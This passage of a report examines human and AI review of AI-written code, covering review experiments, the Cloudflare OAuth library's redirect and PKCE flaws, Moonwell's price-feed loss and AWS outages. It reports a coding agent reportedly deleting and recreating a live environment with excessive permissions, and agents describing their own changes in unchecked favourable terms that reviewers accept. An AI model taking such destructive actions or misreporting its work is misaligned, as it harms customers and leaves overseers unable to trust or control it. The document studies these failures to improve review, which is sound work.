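A coding agent that writes "the input is validated above" makes the same kind of claim as the false notes, and a reviewer may accept it just as easily, though neither experiment varied an author's own description of a change. In Liu and Gao's tests, telling the reviewer to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Checking each claim against the code in a separate request recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been chance. A team can also show the reviewer the original request, which explains the purpose of the change, and withhold the agent's account of how well it did the work.

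### Can AI review replace human review?

Some people conclude from recent discoveries that human review of code has become unnecessary. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI models find serious flaws that people overlooked, sometimes for years.
2. They are therefore better at finding flaws than most people who review code.
3. A change that an AI reviewer accepts is therefore at least as safe as one that a typical person accepts.
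4. A human reviewer therefore adds too little to justify the delay.

There is good evidence that models find flaws people overlooked. Shahriar and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.6's discovery of 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them severe. Cloudflare compares the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, to that of a senior researcher. Yang and colleagues collected 265 flawed changes that the developers of nine major projects had merged. At least one of the eight models explained the flaw in 242 of them.

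That doesn't establish that models are better than most human reviewers. Like SusVibes, the benchmark contains only cases that people had missed, so the original reviewers would score zero on it however good they were. Kumar's benchmark has the opposite bias, because it contains only problems that people did raise, and the models found fewer than a third of them. A fair comparison would give people and models the same new changes and the same kind of access to the code. Many of the famous discoveries also came from long searches in which agents could build and attack the program, which is a much more thorough test than a quick review of one pull request.

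Even if models find more flaws than a typical reviewer, a change may still contain a vulnerability when the model finds none. If 50 of 1,000 changes to login code contained a vulnerability, a reviewer with the best model's 78% recall would catch 39 and miss 11. That is a large improvement, and it may be enough for code whose failures are easy to repair. In a login system, any one of the 11 missed vulnerabilities could let an attacker in.

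A second reviewer can't easily show that no defects remain. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and a team could estimate defects the same way. If two reviewers each find 60 defects and 36 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. But this assumes that a defect missed by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In the example where 32 of 100 defects escaped, the two reviewers had 52 findings in common, so the estimate would be 60 × 60 / 52, or about 69. Since they had found 68 different defects, the team would think that only one was left.

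A human reviewer with much lower recall than the models could still be valuable if they caught some of the 11 remaining vulnerabilities. The case against human review also assumes that people miss the same things as models, but none of these studies measured that overlap, so it's unclear how many of the 11 a person would catch. A person who knows where a program's reports go may object to a password in them, as in the Syft task, while a model that sees only the repository has no particular reason to.

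The companies that rely most on AI review haven't concluded that people are unnecessary. Some of the early patches from Cloudflare's model fixed the original bug but broke something else, and the company now requires a person to approve each fix. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI call overreliance "a serious risk" and warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, even though the company has a commercial interest in wider use of its reviewer.

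## Human review at its most careful and under load

A person reviewing AI-written code keeps faults out only by catching those that the compiler, the tests and the AI reviewers missed. How often they do so depends on what they are looking for and how many other changes are waiting for review. In early 2025, engineers at Cloudflare reviewed an AI-written login library under close to ideal conditions. At another software company, the number of changes per reviewer had doubled after a year of heavy AI use.

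### A login library that experts checked line by line

Developers use the workers-oauth-provider library to make their Cloudflare Workers programs support OAuth, a standard way of granting access to accounts. Claude wrote most of the library under the direction of Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Workers. The developers of the library insisted in its README, which gregorywegory posted on Hacker News, that it was not "vibe coded". They wrote that security experts had thoroughly reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. Varda added that he had expected terrible code to laugh at and was shocked to find it pretty good.

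The task also suited the model. Willison (2025) quotes Varda calling it "a pretty ideal use case" because the library implements a well-known standard with a clear specification. Varda built the library in a few days and estimated that writing it by hand would have taken weeks, maybe months. He counted about five days of heavy work in a Hacker News reply to srhtftw, with minor changes spread over the rest of the month.

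OAuth lets someone give one program access to their account in another without sharing the password. Suppose that Nadia wants an AI assistant to read the files she keeps with a storage service:

1. The assistant sends her browser to the storage service, along with the assistant's ID and a redirect address, which is where the browser should go afterwards.
2. Nadia logs in and approves the request.
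3. The service sends her browser to the redirect address with a one-time code.
4. The assistant sends the code to the service and receives an access token, which works like a key to her files.

Anyone who gets the code may be able to exchange it for the token. The assistant's developers therefore register their redirect addresses in advance, and the service should refuse any other address in step 1.

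PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) adds a second protection. The assistant generates a random secret for each login, sends a scrambled version of it in step 1 and reveals the secret in step 4. The service then scrambles the secret and checks that the result matches what it received in step 1. A thief who intercepts only the code can't complete the exchange.

### The two missing protections

On 1 May 2025, Cloudflare published two flaws in the library through the CVE system, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), the library didn't check the redirect address in step 1. An attacker could lure Nadia to a malicious website, which would send her browser to the storage service with the real assistant's ID but the attacker's redirect address. If the service automatically approved programs she had approved before, as many do, it would send the code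 to the attacker, who could then impersonate her.

The library did check the address in step 4, but by then the attacker already had the code. PKCE would probably not have helped, because the attacker started this login and could have supplied their own secret. The flaw received a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025) lists no workaround, so developers using the library had to install the corrected version, 0.0.5.

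MITRE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) describes the second flaw, CVE-2025-4144. In a downgrade attack, an attacker tricks one side into using a weaker form of the protocol. The usual attack on PKCE removes the scrambled value from the request in step 1. The service then has nothing to compare with the secret in step 4 and, if carelessly implemented, skips the check instead of refusing the request. OpenCVE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) gives this flaw a score of 5.3 and explains that PKCE was optional in OAuth 2.0 but became mandatory in the draft of version 2.1.

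Neither flaw affects a legitimate login. The real assistant sends a registered address and the right secret, so ordinary functional tests pass. One test with an unregistered address would have exposed the first flaw.

The review did catch at least one serious mistake. *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library* (2025), a Hacker News discussion opened by itsadok, quotes the conclusion of Neil Madden, a security specialist outside Cloudflare who examined the library in June 2025. At one point Claude produced "one big flaw" in the cryptographic code, which Madden thought a less experienced engineer would probably have missed. Claude's repair used PBKDF2, a deliberately slow calculation designed for passwords, and the engineer questioned that too, which Madden doubted many people would have done.

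The reviewers found a subtle error in cryptographic code but missed the absence of a check that every introduction to OAuth covers. More expertise would not have prevented the omission. The library's author, presumably Varda, added a note to the first CVE record saying that "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". He wrote that he had been well aware of the rule and had thought about it a lot, but somehow forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

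The team's description of its review may explain the miss. Comparing each line of code with the standard can reveal incorrect lines, but not a missing check, because there is no line to compare. It would have been safer to also go through the standard's requirements and find the code and test for each one. An AI agent could do much of that work, and a person could read the resulting list in about an hour.

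Varda may also have been too involved in the code to review it well. He designed the library, directed the model and regarded himself as the author, so a second person may have done little of the checking. The CVE records don't list who discovered either flaw, so it isn't clear whether someone new to the code found them.

Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* criticises the project more broadly. Ory sells login software, so it benefits from doubts about a free alternative. Its most interesting argument is that an expert reviewer has to build up a detailed understanding of generated code, and the next prompt can change the code so much that they have to start again. If that is right, code generated in five days may be harder to review well than the same amount written over two months.

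One library can't show how often careful reviewers miss such flaws. Researchers have measured that by planting flaws on purpose.

### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people, most of them working software engineers, a 160-line Java change that registered new website users. It contained two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unscrambled password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, then randomly assigned them different instructions.

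| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a 22-item security checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist matched to this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling people to look for security problems made a very large difference, but the checklists added almost nothing, even the short one that pointed towards the flaws. Several AI coding agents responded to security reminders and hints in much the same way.

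Reviewers without the security instruction often said they had been thinking about structure and readability. Three said that finding the weak scrambling wasn't their responsibility. One of them wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." If the security team also assumes that reviewers have checked for security problems, nobody checks for them. The only person in this group who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

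If each reviewer independently has a 46% chance of noticing a flaw, four reviewers give the team about a 91% chance. At the 3% rate for unprompted approval, the team would need about 75 reviewers to reach 90%. That estimate is very rough because the 3% comes from one person in 33, and real reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent. Still, a second unprompted approval would add very little. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites an earlier study by Edmundson and colleagues, who also concluded that finding a vulnerability by hand takes several reviewers, which can make it too expensive to be practical.

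The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code online, with nothing at stake. A maintainer who knows the program might do better, and a reviewer at the end of a long queue of changes might do worse. The rates aren't comparable to the 78% that the best AI model achieved on real vulnerabilities, because the changes were so different.

### Does an AI label make people more careful?

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers become more suspicious or more trusting when told that an AI wrote the code. The 32 participants, practitioners from 20 organisations, each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the output of an invented AI tool and included a prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants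 saw the same parts without the label.

People looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of how thoroughly someone reads, hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but the study didn't measure how many people found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some as a statement of what the code should do. A team can provide the prompt with little effort.

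*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that did measure decisions. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, and varied the code's complexity and whether the label named a person or an AI as the author. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A team may therefore gain more from keeping AI changes small and simple than from labelling them.

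Several other experiments suggest that people defer to AI-written material once they have it in front of them:

- *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared manual review with review that started from comments by ChatGPT. The comments missed more than half of the planted problems on average, and reviewers who received them found no more problems than those who worked alone. The study suggests showing an AI's comments only after the person has submitted their own.
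- *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) offered programmers an AI's solution to a problem they had already attempted. The presence of explanatory comments affected how much of the solution they adopted, and experts were no exception.
- In research at Saarland University (2025), programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely than human pairs to accept suggestions without examining them critically. Sven Apel, who worked on the study, says they assumed that the code would work as intended.

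The last two groups were writing code, not reviewing someone else's, and the ChatGPT in the 2024 experiment was far weaker than current AI reviewers. People who start from a better model's comments could find more problems. But they would still tend to look where the model had looked, and the team needs them to find what the model missed.

### Twice the pull requests

All these experiments gave people a few files and enough time to read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a real company as the number of changes grew. The unnamed company sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between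 January 2024 and April 2026.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their level in early 2025. Part of that rise affected everyone regardless of AI use, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by a factor of about 1.5. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

Pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because it had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

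| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled. The number with a comment from a human reviewer rose by roughly two thirds, while the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. A silent approval doesn't prove neglect, because the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. But it would be surprising if the proportion of flawless changes had risen just as the changes became larger and more numerous.

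The reviews that did take place got slower. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 before the rise. Overall delays still fell in 2026 because more changes bypassed this review. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

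### What a flat revert rate can show

None of this produced an obvious drop in quality. The company merged nearly as large a share of its pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse, because fewer reviews should have led to more reverts if reviewers had previously been stopping many changes that would have broken the product within days.

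The result has at least two possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may have caught few faults of this kind in the first place, which would fit the low detection rates among unprompted reviewers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the right policy depends on which is true. A company needs its AI reviewers if the first is true, but could drop many approvals without replacing them if the second is.

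The revert rate also counts a fault only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. The missing redirect check in Cloudflare's library broke nothing that an honest user would notice, so nobody had a reason to revert anything. A company could merge a hundred such flaws and have no reverts until an attacker exploited one.

The share of changes that are reverted can stay flat while the number of faults grows. If a company goes from merging 1,000 changes a month and reverting 20 to merging 3,000 and reverting 60, the rate is still 2%, but users meet three times as many faults. At the company in the study, reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, bug fixes by 2.6, and pull requests of all kinds by 1.8. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects or new ones. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes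 fixes easier to count.

He and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking what each developer did in the week after merging a change. After an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to fix a bug in the same repository, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. The test is coarse because it doesn't establish that a fix concerned the earlier change.

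The company could run a more direct test by paying experienced engineers to look for defects in a few hundred randomly chosen merged changes, some approved silently and others with written comments. The engineers would be told explicitly to consider security. This would take a few weeks of work and would reveal faults that no user had yet reported.

### What reviewers say and what they do

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Reviewers described themselves as stricter with AI-written code.

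| Answer | Person's pull request | AI's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Working through critical cases myself is enough evidence to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block approval if I still have doubts | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership makes me pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Working through critical cases yourself is probably the best way to find a fault that the tests missed, but it is slow. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which also draws on 239 responses, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Reviewers who intend to spend more time on each change while receiving more changes will have to leave some unread.

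In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in their data from public GitHub projects received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Human comments often gave an agent directions instead of judging its work.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The median gap between these and AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the study weighted results by contributor. The exception was what the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The decline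 in review may therefore come less from AI use in general than from a few people who produce far more code than their colleagues can read.

Reviewers are also turning to AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. An AI summary can save a lot of time on a large change, but if one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third explains it to the reviewer, the reviewer may never form an independent view. Most of the developers (89%) said they check whether an AI's review comments are valid, which helps them catch false alarms but not problems the AI never mentions.

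### Shared knowledge and a person who answers for the code

Code review serves purposes besides finding defects. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which most changes prompted by review improved the code's structure or documentation, not its function. Reviewers also learn how a colleague's part of the program works, so more than one person can repair it later.

That second benefit matters more when an AI wrote the code. A human author understands at least their own change, but someone who merges an agent's work may not. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by the end, and AI had written most of the code. It is possible that nobody read some of those changes. An AI reviewer doesn't fill this gap, because it produces a list of findings, and the team learns little about the parts of the program where it found nothing. In the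 Saarland study, human pairs also discussed a wider range of topics than people paired with an AI, including matters beyond the immediate task.

A team can share knowledge of its code, however, without reading every change before it merges. It could read selected changes after release, when nobody is pressing for approval, and concentrate on the parts of the program it would have to repair in a hurry. This wouldn't stop a security flaw from reaching users, but it would teach people as much as reading before the merge.

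According to Rahman and colleagues, earlier interviews by Alami and colleagues suggest that peer review turns one author's responsibility into something the team shares, and that an AI reviewer disrupts this because it can't take on responsibility. A responsible person can also account for a failure, as the note on Cloudflare's CVE record shows. The library's author could explain how the mistake happened and admit that it was his, and people can consider that when deciding whether to trust the next version.

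Some projects now require a named person to take responsibility for AI-written changes. Naming someone does little if that person approves dozens of changes a week without comment. Reviewers can fairly be held responsible for a change only if they had time to understand it and were free to reject it.

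## Two failures in production: Moonwell's price feed and Amazon's outages

In February 2026, a change to the lending service Moonwell cost its users more than $2 million, although a human reviewer, an AI reviewer and nearly all the voters had approved it. Amazon had several outages that winter, and press reports linked some of them to its AI tools. Amazon's engineers restored their systems, but Moonwell's developers couldn't recover what traders had seized.

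### Collateral, liquidation and price feeds

Moonwell is a set of programs that let users lend and borrow assets on public blockchains, which are shared transaction records that no single company controls. Nobody checks borrowers' income, so they must provide collateral, an asset they can lose. Moonwell accepts cbETH, a token from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The token represents ether (the Ethereum blockchain's currency) that is earning rewards for its owner, so one cbETH is worth a little more than one ether.

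The programs get the collateral's value from a price feed, which developers in this field call an oracle (the word has a different meaning in software testing). If the value of the collateral falls too close to the amount owed, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying part of the debt in exchange for collateral of the same value plus a small bonus. Automated traders, or bots, compete to do this within seconds. As long as the price is right, liquidation protects the people whose assets Moonwell has lent out.

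### A ratio read as a price

At 6:01 pm UTC on 15 February, a proposal called MIP-X43 took effect and moved Moonwell's core markets on two blockchains, Base and Optimism, to new contracts from Chainlink, which supplies price feeds. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the change had a routine purpose, which was to capture some of the profit that traders make by acting first on a price update.

The dollar price of cbETH comes from two numbers:

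dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether)

That day, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or about $2,200, so one ether was worth roughly $1,960. According to Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026), the new configuration didn't multiply the ratio by ether's dollar price. It passed on 1.12 alone, which Moonwell's programs processed as a price of $1.12. Ratios and prices are both plain numbers, so the programs accepted it.

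Suppose that a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $11,000. Ignoring the bonus, the error would have affected the loan like this:

1. The feed reports $1.12, so the collateral appears to be worth $11.20.
2. The program finds that $11.20 can't cover a debt of $11,000 and opens the loan to liquidation.
3. A bot repays $11.20 and receives all 10 tokens.
4. The borrower still owes $10,988.80 but has no collateral left to recover, and so has no reason to repay.

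| Party | Result |
|---|---|
| Bot | Gains $21,988.80 |
| Borrower | Loses $11,000, by giving up $22,000 in tokens and keeping the $11,000 loan |
| Lenders | Lose $10,988.80, known as bad debt |

CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) reports that bots seized 1,096.317 cbETH. The tokens were worth about $2.4 million at the market price but about $1,228 at the false price.

The false price also meant that a few dollars of collateral would have been enough to borrow a cbETH token worth $2,200. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* says that people as well as bots rushed to exploit it. The error left Moonwell with about $1.78 million in bad debt.

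The borrowers' losses come on top of that. *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (The Cryptonomist, 2026) describes Moonwell's proposal to compensate about 181 borrowers with net losses of about $2.68 million. That total is more than the seized tokens were worth at $2,200 each, so the plan must use a different price, cover more liquidations or include other costs. The figures show the rough scale of the loss, but I wouldn't add them together.

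### Minutes to notice, days to repair

According to Rekt, Moonwell's team responded within four minutes, but only another governance vote could correct the feed, and that took five days. Liquidations continued in the meantime, and the recovery plan covers those up to 18 February.

Such a delay normally protects users by giving them time to examine a change and withdraw their money before it takes effect. In this case it kept a harmful price in place after the error was known. The recovery plan includes a proposal to streamline governance, but a faster process for repairs could also let the next bad change through sooner. It would be safer to let a few people pause lending and liquidations in an emergency, but not set a new price. A pause would still be risky for lenders, who are unprotected if the market really does fall during it.

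Moonwell had lost even more to a false price three months earlier. In November 2025, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*, a feed valued another token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ether ($5.8 billion) each. Within 30 seconds, too fast for a person watching a dashboard to stop it, an attacker had used the error to borrow huge amounts of other tokens.

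A simple automatic check could have stopped both losses. A program that rejects any price differing from the previous one by more than half would reject both a token price of $5.8 billion and a 99.95% fall in a single step. A real crash might occasionally trigger the rule, and someone would then have to look at the market and decide whether to accept the price. That seems like little extra work for a service that had just lost $3.7 million.

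### Who wrote the faulty change and who approved it

Rekt traces the change to a pull request that lists Claude as a co-author. A person and GitHub's AI tool Copilot both reviewed it. Token holders then voted 99.1% in favour of the proposal.

ForkLog reports that Pashov, who audits blockchain programs for flaws, linked the loss to "vibe coding" with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Cointelegraph's *Moonwell hit by $1.78M exploit as AI vibe coding debate reaches DeFi*, he did so because several commits listed Claude as a co-author. That is good evidence that the developer used Claude, and Web3 Is Going Just Great also says that an AI tool at least partly developed the pull requests. But this doesn't show whether the model or the developer chose the wrong feed. A developer could easily make the same mistake without AI by picking the ratio from a list of feeds with similar names.

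Rekt puts more of the blame on people who approve AI-written code without understanding it. That is a more useful focus, because the approvals failed regardless of who wrote the line. But the people who approved this change were poorly placed to catch the error. Voters were deciding whether Moonwell should adopt the new contracts, and presumably few of them read the configuration. A code reviewer, human or AI, could see which feed the program would use, but had to know what kind of number that feed returns to spot the mistake.

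The change was supposed to leave prices almost exactly as they were, so the old prices could be used to check the new ones, as in a migration. A team can run such a proposal on a copy of the blockchain and print each asset's old and new prices side by side. For cbETH, they would have been about $2,200 and $1.12. The proposal took effect, so presumably no check that could block it made this comparison.

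### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. It lasted 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the event cited in a Financial Times report that GeekWire summarises. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to change the system. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the programs and settings the service needs to run.

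This often makes sense for a test system, because a fresh copy can clear a stubborn fault and nobody depends on the old one. In a live system, customers have to wait until the new copy works. TechTarget notes that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

Amazon accepts that the interruption happened. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates the company's public rebuttal to 20 February. In it, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the event was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and led to no inquiries from customers. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, reporting for Reuters, add that the region was in mainland China. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this explanation, and its rebuttal doesn't give the length of the interruption. The Financial Times's sources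 were anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives.

The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees blamed it on Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial is therefore about which part of the company had the problem and doesn't address what the AI tool did.

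Kiro has safeguards that should have prevented the deletion. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon says the tool by default asks for authorization before taking any action. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push a change. But Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that engineer had more access than expected. A system that checks only whether an account may delete something will treat the agent's command the same as the engineer's.

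Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", since any tool or a manual command could have caused the same problem. The access settings would have let a person delete the environment too, but permission alone would not have led anyone to do it. If the press account is right, the interruption required both the excessive permissions and the agent's decision to delete the environment, and better control of either would have prevented it. Fixing the permissions was still the right first step, because Amazon can enforce them but can't guarantee what an agent will decide. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

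One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Customers in one region couldn't see their costs for half a day, but their own programs kept running.

### Four retail incidents in a week

The failures on Amazon's shopping site in early March were much more visible. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage on 5 March. Shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), and Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

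Amazon's managers discussed the incidents on 10 March. An internal document for the meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern that went back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions and reported that somebody had removed the phrase before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been trying to hide the problem or to correct a mistaken diagnosis.

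Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say whether this was the six-hour outage. It says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. "Unrelated to AI" is hard to accept as stated, because the engineer made the error by following the AI tool's advice. But Amazon's point about the spread is a good one, because containing errors helps whatever their source.

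Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-written". If an engineer asks an AI tool what to do and then makes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. This distinction could reconcile the two accounts of a single incident, but it doesn't explain why the first version of the document described a pattern of incidents.

The Financial Times also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. But Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, had written to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site, according to CNBC's account of the documents,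 which Roytburg cites.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems whose failure directly affects shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If these rules applied to every change to those systems, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special approval rule for AI users while still requiring much more human review. Such a policy would also be easier to enforce than one based on AI use, because reviewers wouldn't have to find out whether an engineer had used AI.

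Jacobs reports that Amazon had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. A usage target gives engineers a reason to accept an AI's suggestion even when they have doubts, so the new emphasis is an improvement, whether or not the outages prompted it.

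### Code that waits and commands that don't

Moonwell's faulty configuration was in a pull request and then a proposal before it affected anyone, so people had time to run it, read it or ask a specialist about it. But an agent's command to a live system takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. A rule requiring human review of all AI-written code would not have applied to the reported deletion in Cost Explorer, because deleting an environment requires no new code.

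When an agent takes actions itself, permissions have to provide much of the protection that review provides for code. A team can give an agent its own account with fewer rights than the engineer using the agent has. For example, the agent might be able to read any log and restart a program, but not delete anything that customers depend on. Telling the agent to be careful is weaker protection, and it wasn't enough during Bun's port.

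A team can also let people read a dangerous action before it happens. Instead of deleting the environment itself, the agent writes down the exact commands it proposes, and ordinary software runs them only after someone approves. This adds a few minutes in an emergency. People may also approve carelessly if the agent asks about every harmless command, so the team should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

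Neither kind of control covers advice. The AI tool needed no permission to change anything, because the retail engineer acted on advice it had drawn from an outdated wiki. The engineer could have checked that advice if the tool had named the wiki page and the date of its last edit.

### How quickly the losses grew

| | Moonwell | Cost Explorer | Retail outage of 5 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Minutes | Probably short, since the service stopped | Probably short, since shoppers couldn't buy anything |
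| Recovery | A vote could correct the price but not return the tokens | Service restored after a reported 13 hours | Site restored after about six hours |
| Who bore the loss | Borrowers and lenders, with compensation proposed for borrowers | AWS customers in one region | Shoppers, sellers and Amazon |

An outage costs more the longer it lasts. If Amazon had restored its shop in three hours instead of six, it would probably have avoided about half of the disruption, and some shoppers who gave up probably came back later and bought the same things. Moonwell's position was worse because nobody could reverse a liquidation without the consent of whoever held the seized tokens. Correcting the price sooner would have prevented only the later seizures.

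Early detection therefore helped Moonwell less than it would have helped Amazon. The team could have limited the damage more by starting with one small market instead of applying MIP-X43 to the core markets on two blockchains. Bots would still have found the error within seconds, but they could have taken only the collateral in that market.

### Would one more reviewer have helped?

A second person would probably have prevented the deletion in Cost Explorer. The decision was short and easy to understand, and an engineer who knew that the environment was live would have had good reason to refuse. Approval would also have taken almost no time compared with a 13-hour interruption. This check would have failed only if the request hadn't shown what the agent was about to do, or if the second person had approved it without reading it.

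Another general approval would probably have added little to Moonwell's review. The change already had several, and in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers without specific instructions missed most planted flaws. A reviewer assigned to write down the dollar price of each asset before and after the change would very likely have seen the problem. But a program can make that comparison more reliably, so a person would have helped most by insisting on it before the vote.

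It's harder to say whether a reviewer would have caught the mistakes behind the retail outages, because Amazon hasn't published the faulty deployment. In the incident with the wiki, a reviewer who had recently worked on the system might have recognised the advice as outdated, but a more senior engineer who relied on the same page would have approved the mistake.

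## Projects and standards that require a human reviewer

Moonwell's faulty change had several approvals, but approving a change is different from reading it, and neither makes anyone answerable for what happens next. Rules for human involvement may require someone to read the code, someone to decide whether it can go ahead, or a person or firm to answer for it by explaining it, repairing it or paying a penalty. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't necessarily meet the others. For example, a manager can approve a release without opening a file, and a company can be responsible for code that none of its staff has read.

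### LLVM: read it before you ask for a review

LLVM is an open-source collection of tools for building compilers, and the Rust and Swift compilers rely on it. In *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kleckner (2026) mentioned positive feedback from the project's council in January. The AI contribution policy is now in LLVM's documentation.

Under LLVM's policy, contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model has written before asking anyone else to look at it. This rule applies to design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code. Contributors must be able to answer questions about their work and should label changes that contain a lot of generated material.

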